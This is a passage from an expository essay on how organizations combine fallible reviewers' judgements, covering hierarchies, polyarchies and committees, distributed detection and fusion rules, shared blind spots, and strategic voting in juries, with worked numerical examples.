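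Large polyarchies also save work. However many parallel reviewers there are, they will carry out fewer than 1,306 reviews of the 1,000 items because most items are accepted early, whereas a committee's total has no such limit. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that polyarchies may therefore have an advantage where large organizations are desirable. But saving work is a weak reason to choose a large polyarchy if false approvals do serious harm, since ten parallel reviewers in the standing example would accept about 45 of the 50 bad items.

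### How robust the best rule is

Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan, two economists at Bar-Ilan University, studied committee rules in a series of papers. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997) derives the best rule for a committee of a given size in a general setting that covers several earlier results. When reviewers differ in skill, the best rule also gives more weight to the better ones. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001) examines how robust hierarchies and polyarchies are to changes in the organization's size, and concludes that either one is usually an inferior structure.

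In the standing example, unanimity is the best rule for a committee of two if c is above 10.7, for three if c is above 48, for four if c is above 216 and for five if c is above 974. The first three figures are the same as the break-even points for lengthening a chain, because in both cases the question is whether one refusal should block an item that everyone else has approved. An organization with c = 20 should therefore require unanimity from two reviewers but not from three. Organizations can easily get this wrong when they add reviewers and let everyone keep a veto.

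Koh reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*. He lets the organization choose the reviewers' cutoff along with n and k, and finds that if each reviewer costs money, hierarchy and polyarchy are the only structures that can be optimal. Hierarchy is best when the investment environment is mediocre, and polyarchy when it is above average. The argument depends on his claim that organizations of different sizes that use the best cutoff earn the same before paying their reviewers, which makes the smallest feasible one best.

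This claim is hard to reconcile with Sah and Stiglitz's observation that both errors shrink toward zero as a committee grows, provided it requires a fixed share of approvals between p2 and p1. In the standing example, any share between 20 and 90 percent would work. Larger committees of independent reviewers should therefore earn more before costs, whatever cutoff their members use, as long as good projects pass it more often than bad ones. According to Sah and Stiglitz, the cost of reviewing keeps organizations from deciding almost perfectly.

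Ben-Yashar and Nitzan argue in *Quality and structure of organizational decision-making* (1998) that the standard an organization applies determines how skilled its reviewers appear, and therefore which structure is best. Comparing organizations by their standards alone can mislead, since structure and size also affect performance.

Committees also vary in size when members are absent. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees*, compare a committee of fixed size with one that has some number of extra members half the time and the same number fewer the other half. They assume that the two possible answers are equally likely to be right and that members are equally accurate in both cases. Varying the size improves decisions on average under unanimity but worsens them under majority rule.

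If each member is right 80 percent of the time, a committee of five that must approve unanimously decides correctly 66.4 percent of the time, while one that alternates between three and seven members averages 67.8 percent. Alternating helps because each added veto lowers accuracy by less than the one before, so losing two members helps more than gaining two hurts. Under majority rule, alternating lowers accuracy from 94.2 percent with five members to an average of 93.1 percent.

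The note also suggests that unanimity might be preferable to majority rule when committee size varies, but its theorem does not establish this. Under its assumptions, a majority vote of any odd number of members is at least as accurate as one member alone, while a unanimous committee of any size is no more accurate than one member. The result is a reason to worry less about absences under unanimity, but not a reason to adopt unanimity.

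All of this work assumes that members vote according to their own judgement. Sah and Stiglitz prove that this is better than voting against it, whatever the others do, if p1 is at least one half and p2 is at most one half. But they compare only these two ways of voting, so they do not rule out that a member might gain by always approving and leaving the decision to colleagues.

### Mixed structures

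Mixed organizations can contain committees as well as chains and parallel routes. Sah notes that when each level of a hierarchy is a committee, the organization has to choose the number of levels and the size and threshold of each committee.

Christensen and Knudsen, in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* (2010), give a general method for analyzing any structure between pure hierarchy and pure polyarchy. They prove how to build the most reliable structure from a given number of fallible people, and show how reliability changes as people join. They intend the method for the complicated mixtures of the two found in banks, purchasing departments and military intelligence, and illustrate it with an application from a bank.

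A chain of two reviewers can reject far fewer good items if a third reviewer reads whatever the second refuses and can approve it. The first reviewer's refusals remain final. In the standing example, a good item then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.36, which gives about 104 false rejections and 3.6 false approvals. Compared with the chain of two, the organization approves 77 more good items and 1.6 more bad ones, and needs only 94 extra reviews. At c = 20, total harm falls from 220.5 to about 176 units.

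Sah and Stiglitz found it puzzling that simple organizations are so common. A complex committee, such as one in which two subcommittees must both approve, includes the simple committee as a special case, so the best complex design can never do worse. They suggest that simple structures may cope better when circumstances change. Their own assumptions provide another explanation. If all reviewers are equally skilled, make independent errors and read every item, only the number of approvals, not who gave them, carries information about the item, so subcommittees cannot improve on the best single threshold. Subcommittees can still save reading, as in the modified chain, or make use of differences between reviewers.

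### Dividing authority instead of pooling votes

Adding decision-makers can also help when they judge different items. Sah compares people who each govern part of a society to investment managers who each control an equal part of a fortune and act independently. If the managers are chosen at random from the same pool, dividing the fortune among more of them leaves the average return unchanged but makes the overall return less variable, because one bad manager can lose only one part. He therefore conjectures that more centralized societies perform more erratically. He leaves open whether their average performance also differs in practice, since centralization may improve coordination but may also cause delays and garble communication.

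Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested the conjecture on economic growth. They found that growth rates varied more among centralized countries than among less centralized ones, and also varied more over time within each centralized country. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. This agrees with Sah's prediction but does not show that his mechanism is responsible, and Almeida and Ferreira consider their evidence also consistent with a separate theory by the economist Dani Rodrik. The finding also does not directly address how many people should judge one item, because Sah's rulers spread their mistakes over separate decisions, while committee members try to outvote each other's mistakes on the same one.

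### Reviewers who want different things

So far, the reviewers have shared one standard for what makes an item good and have reached different verdicts only because they observe it imperfectly. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) drop this assumption in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. They give each member a utility function, which describes how much that member values each possible outcome, and add random error to turn utilities into probabilities of approval. They then combine these probabilities under unanimity or polyarchy and ask what utility function would make a single person behave like the whole organization.

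Under unanimity, the organization's utility for each outcome is close to the lowest of the first member's utility, the second member's utility and their sum. Under polyarchy, it is close to the highest of the three. Unanimity therefore magnifies dislikes and dampens enthusiasm, while polyarchy does the reverse. Neither rule gives the average of the members' utilities, which earlier marketing research had assumed.

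In Csaszar and Eklund's example, one member values an outcome x at 5 + x and the other at −5 + 3x. The organization considers a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. Either member alone would value the bet at its average, zero. Csaszar and Eklund calculate that the unanimous organization values it the same as a certain loss of 2.5, and the polyarchy the same as a certain gain of 4.4. On the same figures, the unanimous organization would need at least a 73 percent chance of winning to take the bet, and the polyarchy only 11 percent.

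Whether a veto makes an organization risk-averse depends on what its members vote on. These figures assume that the organization applies its combined utility to the win and the loss separately and then averages the results. If the two members voted on the bet as a whole, each would judge it by its average, and the organization would treat it exactly like a guaranteed outcome of zero under either rule. Unanimity would still almost always reject the bet and polyarchy would almost always accept it, but only because one member likes an outcome of zero and the other does not.

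## What detection theory says about combining separate judgements

Military engineers faced the same problem when they used radar, sonar and infrared sensors spread over a wide area to detect targets in noisy data. If the sensors sent everything they recorded to one computer, it could make the best possible decision, but this takes a lot of bandwidth and makes the whole system depend on one machine. In distributed detection, each sensor instead reduces its observation to a short message, often a single bit for "target" or "no target", and a fusion center combines the messages into one decision. Viswanathan and Varshney's *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997) lists the advantages as less communication, greater reliability and lower cost. Distributed detection loses some accuracy, however, because the fusion center receives only part of the information.

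Tenney and Sandell began the study of this problem in 1981 with two sensors and no fusion center. Each sensor made its own yes-or-no decision, and the penalty depended on both decisions together. They showed that each sensor should compare the likelihood ratio of its observation with a cutoff. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observation is when a target is present than when it is absent. Tsitsiklis's survey *Decentralized Detection* says their proof contains all the essential ingredients of the later results for many sensors and a fusion center. These results assume that the sensors' observations are independent of each other, given whether a target is present.

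In review, we can treat a good item as the target. An approval is then a report of a target, p1 is the detection probability and p2 is the false-alarm probability. Engineers call the serial rule "AND" and the parallel rule "OR". For an inspector who looks for faults, the target is a bad item and the two rules swap, as they did in the warning chain.

Engineers use "parallel" and "serial" differently from Sah and Stiglitz. In a parallel network, every detector reports directly to the fusion center, which may apply any rule, including unanimity. In a serial network, or tandem, each detector passes a message to the next, which combines it with its own observation. A detector in a tandem has a veto only if the designer gives it one.

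### Fusion rules as points on a curve

Engineers judge a detector by plotting its detection probability against its false-alarm probability. Lowering a single detector's cutoff moves it along a curve from refusing everything to approving everything. If the reviewers keep their cutoffs fixed, each fusion rule gives one point on the same graph. The points for the reviewers in the standing example are as follows.

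| Fusion rule | Bad items accepted | Good items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AND of three | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| AND of two | 4% | 81% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| OR of two | 36% | 99% |
| OR of three | 48.8% | 99.9% |

Combinations that cause equal total harm lie on a straight line whose slope is c times the odds that an item is bad, which is c/19 here. The line from "AND of two" to "OR of two" has a slope of 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56, so an organization with two reviewers should switch between these rules when c is about 10.7. A single reviewer lies exactly on that line, and two of three lies well above it.

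An organization that cannot agree on c can instead use the graph to apply what statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. It sets the highest false-alarm probability it will tolerate and accepts as many good items as it can within that limit. Suppose three reviewers may let through at most 10 percent of bad items. The two-of-three rule accepts slightly more than that, while unanimity meets the limit but rejects more than a quarter of the good items. If the organization applies the two-of-three rule to a random 96 percent of items and requires unanimity for the rest, it accepts 10 percent of bad items and 96 percent of good ones. Few applicants would tolerate such a lottery. The organization can avoid it if reviewers can adjust their cutoffs finely, since making one reviewer slightly stricter can bring the panel's false-alarm rate down to the limit.

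### Weighing the verdicts

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how a center should combine the verdicts it receives from detectors whose accuracy is fixed and known. Tenney and Sandell had not considered this problem.

Their rule extends the odds calculation behind the best threshold to reviewers who differ in accuracy. Reviewer i's approval now multiplies the odds that an item is good by p1ᵢ/p2ᵢ, and a refusal multiplies them by (1 − p1ᵢ)/(1 − p2ᵢ). The final odds must still exceed c. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule is to accept if

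w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ > ln(c·B/G),

where wᵢ is ln(p1ᵢ/p2ᵢ) for an approval and ln((1 − p1ᵢ)/(1 − p2ᵢ)) for a refusal. The weights depend only on how accurate the reviewers are, while the base rate and the cost ratio affect only the limit on the right.

In the standing example, an approval adds ln 4.5, or 1.50, and a refusal adds ln 0.125, or −2.08. One of each gives −0.58, so a split verdict justifies acceptance only if ln(c/19) is below −0.58, which again means c is below about 10.7. When reviewers are equally accurate, the formula reduces to a k-of-n rule, so it offers something new only when their accuracy differs.

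Suppose a stronger reviewer, who approves 98 percent of good items and 5 percent of bad ones, joins a reviewer from the standing example. The strong reviewer's approval adds 2.98 to the sum, and refusal adds −3.86. If the strong reviewer approves and the weak one refuses, the sum is 0.90, and the organization should accept the item if c is below about 47. If the weak reviewer approves and the strong one refuses, the sum is −2.36, and the organization should accept only if c is below 1.8. Both cases have one approval out of two, so any rule that only counts votes treats them the same. For any c between 1.8 and 47, the organization should follow the strong reviewer, whatever the weak one decides.

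With a second weak reviewer, the sum at c = 20 now exceeds the limit if and only if the strong reviewer and at least one weak reviewer approve. The table compares the possible rules on the usual 1,000 items.

| Panel and rule | False rejections | False approvals | Harm at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer alone | 19 | 2.5 | 69 |
| Strong and one weak, both must approve | 112 | 0.5 | 122 |
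| Strong and one weak, either may approve | 2 | 12 | 242 |
| Strong and two weak, two of three | 13 | 2.8 | 69 |
| Strong and two weak, weighted | 28 | 0.9 | 46 |

The two-of-three vote does no better than the strong reviewer working alone, though it takes three times as many reviews. The weighted rule differs from the vote only when the two weak reviewers outvote the strong one. That happens with about 15 good items and 2 bad ones, which is too many bad ones when c is 20.

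*Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* credits Chow with proving, before Chair and Varshney, that a weighted majority is the best way to combine independent pattern recognizers. It also notes that political economists had long studied the unweighted case as the Condorcet jury model.

The main practical obstacle is that the organization has to know each reviewer's error rates. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that these rates are not readily available even for sensors, and proposes estimating them by comparing each detector's verdicts with the panel's final decision. But if most of the panel makes the same mistake, this method counts the mistake as correct and treats whoever disagreed as wrong.

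Even a perfect record of outcomes may be too short to give reliable weights. The standing example has only 50 bad items in 1,000, so a reviewer whose true p2 is 0.2 could easily appear to have a p2 anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31. The weight of that reviewer's approval would then fall anywhere from about 2.3 down to 1.1. The strong reviewer has about a 1-in-13 chance of refusing all 50 bad items, and the formula would then give that reviewer's approvals infinite weight. An organization with records of this size can probably identify its clearly better reviewers, but it should not trust the exact weights.

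### Choosing cutoffs and the fusion rule together

So far the reviewers' cutoffs have been fixed. If the designer can also set them, each reviewer's best cutoff depends on the fusion rule and on the other reviewers' cutoffs, because a verdict matters only when it changes the outcome.

Suppose there are two reviewers and c is 19, so that accepting everything would break even. A lone reviewer should approve an item if the observation is more likely to come from a good item than from a bad one, which is a cutoff of 1 on the likelihood ratio. Under AND, the reviewer's verdict matters only if the colleague approves. That approval multiplies the odds that the item is good by 4.5, so the cutoff should drop to 1/4.5, or 0.22. Under OR, the verdict matters only if the colleague refuses, so the cutoff should rise to 8. The same reviewer judging the same items should therefore require a likelihood ratio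 36 times as high under OR as under AND. This is the likelihood-ratio version of Sah and Stiglitz's finding that parallel reviewers should be stricter.

These figures assume that the colleague's cutoff stays fixed. When the first reviewer's cutoff changes, the colleague's best cutoff changes too, which in turn changes the first reviewer's best cutoff. Tsitsiklis writes this as a system of equations in which each cutoff depends on all the others. A solution guarantees only that no change to a single cutoff would help, so the designer may still be able to do better by changing several at once.

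The usual method is to improve one detector at a time and repeat. This never makes overall performance worse, and according to Tsitsiklis it works well in practice, but it can fail to reach the best design. One variant re-optimizes the fusion rule after every change to a detector, because the fusion rule matters much more than any single cutoff. Numerical experiments suggest that moderate errors in the cutoffs have little effect on performance. When an organization's reviewers become stricter or more lenient, adjusting the voting rule is probably the most important change to make.

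Using the same cutoff is not always best, even for equally skilled reviewers. In an example from Tenney and Sandell, two sensors incur no penalty if both decide correctly, a small penalty if one errs and an enormous penalty if both do. They should then use such different cutoffs that they nearly always disagree, because when they disagree, one of them must be right. Tsitsiklis calls these penalties somewhat artificial, but he later found a case where different cutoffs are best even though only errors in the final decision count.

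For a case of the second kind, suppose there are 500 good items and 500 bad ones, and a false approval is as bad as a false rejection. Two reviewers each privately grade every item as high, middling or low. A good item is equally likely to get any grade. A bad item gets a low grade 80 percent of the time and a middling one 20 percent of the time, but never a high one. Each reviewer can report only approval or refusal, and an item is approved if at least one reviewer approves it. This is the best fusion rule for all three pairs of cutoffs below.

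| What the reviewers approve | False rejections | False approvals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve only high grades | 222 | 0 | 222 |
| One approves high only, the other high and middling | 111 | 100 | 211 |
| Both approve high and middling grades | 56 | 180 | 236 |

Making one reviewer lenient saves 111 good items and lets in 100 bad ones. Making the other lenient too lets in 80 more bad items but saves only 56 more good ones, because the first lenient reviewer has already saved many of the middling ones. The best pair therefore has one strict reviewer and one lenient one.

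In this design, the strict reviewer rejects middling items even though five out of eight of them are good. Tsitsiklis warns more generally that the messages that work best for the network can be very poor as the sensors' own decisions. The organization would make 187 errors instead of 211 if both reviewers reported their full grades, because it could then accept items with at least one high grade or two middling ones. Tsitsiklis reports that four or five possible messages per sensor sometimes bring a network very close to the accuracy of pooling all the data, so asking reviewers for a grade on a short scale may recover most of the accuracy that a yes-or-no vote loses.

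Giving sensors different cutoffs seldom improves detection much. *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* (Irving and Tsitsiklis, 1992) proves that two sensors with independent, normally distributed observations can use the same rule with no loss of performance. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1988) proves that with two hypotheses, such as good and bad, identical cutoffs become optimal as the number of identical sensors grows. Engineers therefore often impose a common cutoff, which makes a k-of-n rule optimal and shortens the calculation. Viswanathan and Varshney cite a proof that the extreme cases, OR (k = 1) and AND (k = n), are both suboptimal when there are many sensors.

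### Passing a verdict down the line

In a tandem, the second detector receives the first one's report and adjusts its cutoff accordingly. With reviewers from the standing example and c = 19, the second reviewer should require a likelihood ratio of at least 0.22 to approve if the first approved, and at least 8 if the first refused. A refusal therefore makes approval harder but not impossible. Sah and Stiglitz's serial review is the special case in which no evidence can overcome the first reviewer's refusal, and their parallel review is the case in which no evidence can overturn the first reviewer's approval.

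Viswanathan and Varshney show that with two detectors, the best tandem always does at least as well as the best parallel network. The second detector can form a preliminary verdict and combine it with the first detector's message as the fusion center would have done. It can also do better, because it still has its own observation in full. No such result covers longer tandems, and in 1997 nobody knew how many detectors it takes before the parallel network does better. The best order is also unsettled, and there are examples in which the intuitive choice of putting the better detectors at the end is a mistake.

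Long tandems do badly because each detector passes on only one bit, which cannot convey all the information from the earlier detectors. Suppose that c is 20, that each reviewer has only a favorable or unfavorable impression of an item, with the accuracy of the standing example, and that each makes the best decision available. The second reviewer will approve only if both impressions are favorable, so the third receives a verdict that is more reliable than any single impression. If the second approved and the third reviewer's own impression is unfavorable, the odds that the item is good are still 48 to 1, so the third approves. If the second refused and the third reviewer's impression is favorable, the odds are only 17 to 1, so the third refuses. The third reviewer therefore always repeats the second's verdict, and so does everyone after that. However long the line, it does 220.5 units of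 harm, the same as two reviewers in series, while a committee of five that needs three approvals does 66.

A planner could improve the line by having the second reviewer forward an approval if either of the first two impressions is favorable, and letting the third reviewer block the item. Three reviewers would then cause about 176 units of harm. But the second reviewer would have to forward items they would not accept, and a two-of-three committee would still cause less harm, at 131 units. This is because the committee counts all the favorable impressions, while the third reviewer in a line receives only one bit, which isn't enough to tell whether the earlier reviewers had zero, one or two.

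The difference grows with the number of detectors. In a parallel network the error probability falls exponentially, so each added detector eventually reduces it by the same factor. For the reviewers in the standing example this factor is about 0.71, so every two additional members roughly halve the harm. In *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008), Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win studied networks shaped like trees, in which groups of sensors report to intermediate nodes. They proved that if one error probability is capped, the other still falls exponentially as the tree grows, provided that the number of levels stays below a fixed limit. They proved separately that it falls more slowly than exponentially in a tandem. Intermediate levels therefore do not ruin a large organization's accuracy if it grows by adding people to each level, but they can if it keeps adding levels.

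Tandems also share the delays of a hierarchy, and a broken link in the middle cuts off everything the earlier detectors contributed.

### When observations depend on one another

Finding the best design is laborious even when the observations are independent. A sensible fusion rule never switches from accepting to refusing when one more detector approves. Viswanathan and Varshney report that there are 168 such rules for four detectors and 7,581 for five. The designer has to find the best cutoffs for each one. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win call the search rather intractable even for a moderate number of nodes, which is why much of the theory deals with how fast errors fall in very large networks.

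Without independence, the basic result about cutoffs also fails. Tsitsiklis gives the example of two sensors that always observe the same value, which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with higher values pointing more strongly to one hypothesis. If one sensor reports whether the value is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the fusion center can work out the value exactly. If each sensor instead reports whether the value is above a cutoff, the fusion center can distinguish only three groups of values. Similarly, two reviewers who read the same file in the same way may be more useful if they answer different questions about it than if both give an overall verdict.

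Without cutoffs, there are far more possible rules to search. If each of two sensors can observe 20 different values, there are 441 pairs of cutoffs to try, but about a trillion pairs of arbitrary yes-or-no rules. Tsitsiklis reports a proof that deciding whether two sensors with one-bit messages can meet a given error target is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case and doubt that one exists, though particular cases may be easy.

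Combining verdicts is a simpler task when the detectors are already fixed, but the fusion center needs far more information. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated verdicts. The extended rule uses the correlations within every pair, every three and every larger group of detectors, separately for good and bad items. Five reviewers require 52 correlations and ten require 2,026, which an organization with 50 bad items on record could not estimate.

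Discussion makes reviewers' judgements dependent even if they start with independent evidence. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard*, studied people who repeatedly announce their current opinion and see the opinions of some of the others. After the first round, each person can add up the evidence behind the opinions they saw. From then on, they must also work out who influenced whom, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Hazła and colleagues prove that this calculation is NP-hard by the third round. Even when the combined evidence is almost conclusive, it can be hard to tell which way it points. They do not claim that such cases are common, and they give fast methods for some networks, but a group that talks at length cannot count on combining its evidence correctly.

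### Where human reviewers differ from sensors

Engineers can measure a sensor's error rates by testing it against known targets, and the rates usually stay the same when the sensor becomes part of a network. Human reviewers get tired, learn and change their standards, so their error rates can change. p1 is also hard to estimate because the outcomes of refused items are unknown.

Unlike a sensor, a person might also abandon the cutoff the designer sets if it makes their own verdicts look bad. The strict reviewer in the grading example must reject many items that are probably good, and the lenient one makes all 100 of the false approvals. If their employer judges them on their individual error rates, both have a reason to move away from the cutoffs that are best for the organization. To use the theory, an employer would have to judge the panel as a whole, or let reviewers report what they think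 and use the fusion rule to set the strictness.

Human reviewers have an advantage over one-bit sensors because they can explain their verdicts. A colleague who hears why a reviewer rejected an item can check whether the objection is sound, which is impossible with yes-or-no votes alone, however they are weighted.

Independence is the assumption that human reviewers are most likely to break. Reviewers of the same item often read the same documents, have similar training and know what their colleagues decided. Chair and Varshney's formula then counts the shared evidence several times, so a unanimous decision looks more certain than it should.

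## When reviewers share blind spots or anticipate one another

Most of the figures so far come from multiplying error rates, which is correct only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently and report what they see. Independence means that, among bad items, one reviewer's approval does not make the other's more likely, and the same holds among good items. Both assumptions often fail, and serial review depends heavily on them.

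### A fault that everyone misses

Suppose one bad item in ten has a fault that no reviewer notices, so everyone approves it. For p2 to stay at 0.2 overall, each reviewer must approve one in nine of the other bad items, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Mistakes on those items, and on good ones, remain independent. A chain of n reviewers then approves a bad item with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

Two reviewers in series pass about 11 percent of bad items instead of 4 percent, and no chain, however long, passes less than 10 percent. The table shows the results for the standing example.

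| Reviewers in series | False approvals, independent errors | False approvals, shared blind spot | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 180.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 257 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 327 |

Each added reviewer still rejects a tenth of the good items that reach them but catches hardly any additional bad ones. A second reviewer is worth adding only if c is above about 19, compared with 10.7 under independence. A third requires c above about 156 instead of 48, and a fourth above about 1,260 instead of 216.

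False rejections would grow more slowly if the reviewers also rejected the same good items. If everyone rejected the same 5 percent of good items, for example, a chain of three would make about 183 false rejections instead of 257. Reviewers who always agreed would make the same decisions as a single reviewer, so the organization would gain nothing by paying the others.

The blind spot affects other arrangements less. At c = 20, the harm from a chain of two rises from 220.5 to about 292 units, barely below the 295 from one reviewer. The harm from a two-of-three committee rises from 131 to 157. With two reviewers in parallel, the harm falls from 369.5 to 298, because the second reviewer now approves fewer of the bad items that the first one rejected.

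An organization would have trouble finding this blind spot in its records. Each reviewer approves 20 percent of bad items with or without it, so individual error rates don't reveal it. The organization would have to count the bad items that both reviewers approved. Out of 50 bad items, that count would average 5.6 with the blind spot and 2 without it, but even with the blind spot it would be three or fewer about 18 percent of the time. And a fault that everyone misses gets into the records only if it later causes visible trouble.

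### When a refusal makes approval more credible

If three independent reviewers all approve an item, the odds that it is good are 1,731 to 1. If they share the blind spot, the odds are only 137 to 1, slightly lower than the 139 to 1 when both reviewers on a panel of two approve. Nearly all the bad items that get past two reviewers are ones that fool everybody, so a third approval doesn't help rule them out.

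If two reviewers approve and one refuses, the odds that the item is good are 156 to 1, which is higher than after three approvals. The refusal counts against the item, but it also rules out the possibility that the item is a bad one that every reviewer approves. For c between 137 and 156, the organization should therefore accept items with one refusal and reject those that all three approved. This range is narrow, and the result depends on a blind spot that leads every reviewer to approve certain bad items every time.

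Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quotes an article that makes a similar argument about juries. There the common cause is herding, in which jurors follow one another instead of judging for themselves. The more jurors agree, the more likely they are to have herded, so beyond some point further votes to convict add almost no evidence of guilt. A dissenting vote is direct evidence of innocence, but it also suggests that the other jurors judged for themselves. Whether the second effect can outweigh the first depends on how common herding is.

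### Where shared mistakes come from

Downer explains why backup systems in engineering fail together, and several of his reasons apply to people. Design teams that have similar professional cultures and work from the same problem statement tend to produce similar designs, even if they never meet. Reviewers with the same training likewise tend to look for the same faults.

They also tend to read the same documents. When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, its guidance computer and the identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both had produced a number too large to handle. Similarly, a second reviewer who receives the same incomplete file as the first is likely to make the same mistake. In another of Downer's cases, several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 airliner because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines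 without their sealing rings.

Even reviewers with nothing in common will make mistakes together if some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the bad items each have a 35 percent chance of fooling a reviewer and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent, but two reviewers in series pass 6.25 percent of bad items instead of 4 percent. Items outside everyone's experience are the extreme case. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

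Seeing an earlier verdict can have the same effect. In the tandem described above, everyone after the second reviewer had good reason to repeat that reviewer's verdict, so the later signatures added no evidence.

Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by making them different from one another. They may give the work to separate teams, or require one team to write its software in a different programming language. They can use different inputs, as when navigators check a satellite position against landmarks. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans must have a different person do the same maintenance job on each engine. According to Downer, experiments appear to show that diverse backups are safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would be.

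In the standing example, suppose two reviewers in series share the blind spot. Adding an outsider who is no more accurate, but whose errors are independent of theirs, reduces false approvals from 5.6 to 1.1. Adding an insider, who has the same blind spot, reduces them only to 5.1. Both would reject the same number of good items. The outsider is worth adding if c is above about 17, and the insider only if c is above 156.

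The right decision also depends on who dissents. If the two insiders approve and the outsider refuses, the odds that the item is good are about 17 to 1, so at c = 20 the organization should reject it. If the only refusal comes from an insider, who shares the blind spot, the odds are 156 to 1 and the organization should accept. An organization that overrules every lone dissenter will therefore lose most of the benefit of adding an outsider.

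### Voting as if one's vote decides

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for large panels in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that a majority errs falls toward zero as the jury grows. *Commitee decisions* notes that the theorem assumes jurors' private information is independent, given the truth. With the shared blind spot, a majority vote would still accept one bad item in ten, however large the panel.

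Most proofs of the theorem also assume that jurors vote sincerely, meaning that they vote for whatever their own information favors. Austen-Smith and Banks found in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that it may be irrational for everyone to vote this way, even when all the jurors want the same outcome.

The reason is that a vote matters only when it changes the outcome, which is also why reviewers lower their cutoffs under AND. If conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others vote to convict, so the juror can assume that they will. If the others vote sincerely, their votes are strong evidence of guilt, perhaps strong enough to outweigh the juror's own doubts.

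In "Convicting the Innocent" (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer looked for a Nash equilibrium in jury voting, a set of strategies in which no juror can do better by changing only their own. According to the summary in Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), sincere voting is never an equilibrium under unanimity in their model. When jurors vote strategically, unanimity convicts more innocent people and acquits more guilty ones than many other rules do.

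The same thing can happen in the standing example, with approval in place of conviction. Suppose c is 20, three reviewers must all approve, and one of them has an unfavorable impression of an item. If the other two vote sincerely and both approve, the odds that the item is good are still 48 to 1, so the doubtful reviewer should approve as well. But they cannot all reason this way, because if the others approved everything, their approvals would be no evidence. The odds would then be only 2.4 to 1, and the doubtful reviewer should refuse. In the equilibrium where all three use the same strategy, each approves about 14 percent of the items that made an unfavorable impression. In a panel of seven, that share rises to 59 percent.

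| Panel and rule, c = 20 | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimous, sincere votes | 0.4 | 257 |
| Three, unanimous, strategic votes | 1.6 | 224 |
| Seven, unanimous, sincere votes | under 0.01 | 496 |
| Seven, unanimous, strategic votes | 3.1 | 241 |
| Seven, five must approve, sincere votes | 0.2 | 24 |

With seven strategic reviewers, unanimity produces about 13 times as many false approvals and ten times as many false rejections as the five-of-seven rule. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes a related result, the Jury Paradox, in which the probability of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity never falls to zero, however large the jury. In the standing example, false approvals approach 4.4 as the panel grows.

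The problem here is a threshold that is too high for the panel's size and the stakes, rather than the reviewers' behavior. Strategic voting by the panel of seven reduces total harm from 496 units to 303, though one reviewer working alone would cause only 295. In this model, a reviewer has reason to vote sincerely exactly when the threshold is the best one for sincere voters. For seven reviewers at c = 20, that threshold is five votes, and under it nobody gains by voting against their own impression.

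The same reasoning applies to a chain. The last reviewer knows that everyone else has approved, while the first has to assume that everyone else will. The experiments with mock juries address whether people actually think this way.

Sah and Stiglitz defended their fixed error rates by comparing sincere voting only with voting against one's own judgement. They left out the option of approving everything. In the panel of three, if all three members vote sincerely, the panel acts as a chain of three, which does 265 units of harm. If one member always approves and the other two vote sincerely, it acts as a chain of two, which does only 220.5. Sah and Stiglitz dismissed such uninformative voting in a footnote because a planner who could tell everyone how to vote would prefer a smaller committee. That argument does not cover members who choose their own votes in a committee of fixed size, a case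 Sah and Stiglitz go on to consider.

McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* offers partial reassurance by showing that whenever sincere voting leads to Condorcet's conclusions, some equilibrium does too. When everyone has the same goal, the best joint plan is an equilibrium, because if a member could improve the result by deviating, the plan would not be the best.

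But the members may not find that equilibrium. In the unanimous panel of seven, one equilibrium has two members judging every item on its merits and the other five approving everything. This results in 220.5 units of harm, compared with 303 when all seven use the same strategy. This arrangement works only if the members know which two are judging. Anyone outside the panel would see seven approvals that rest on two people's judgement.

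### Hung juries and second panels

In the model of Feddersen and Pesendorfer, one juror's vote is enough to acquit. But according to Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Aquittals*, 49 states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases. Oregon appears to be the exception, since ten of twelve jurors can acquit there. Elsewhere, if the jurors cannot agree, the jury is hung and the judge declares a mistrial.

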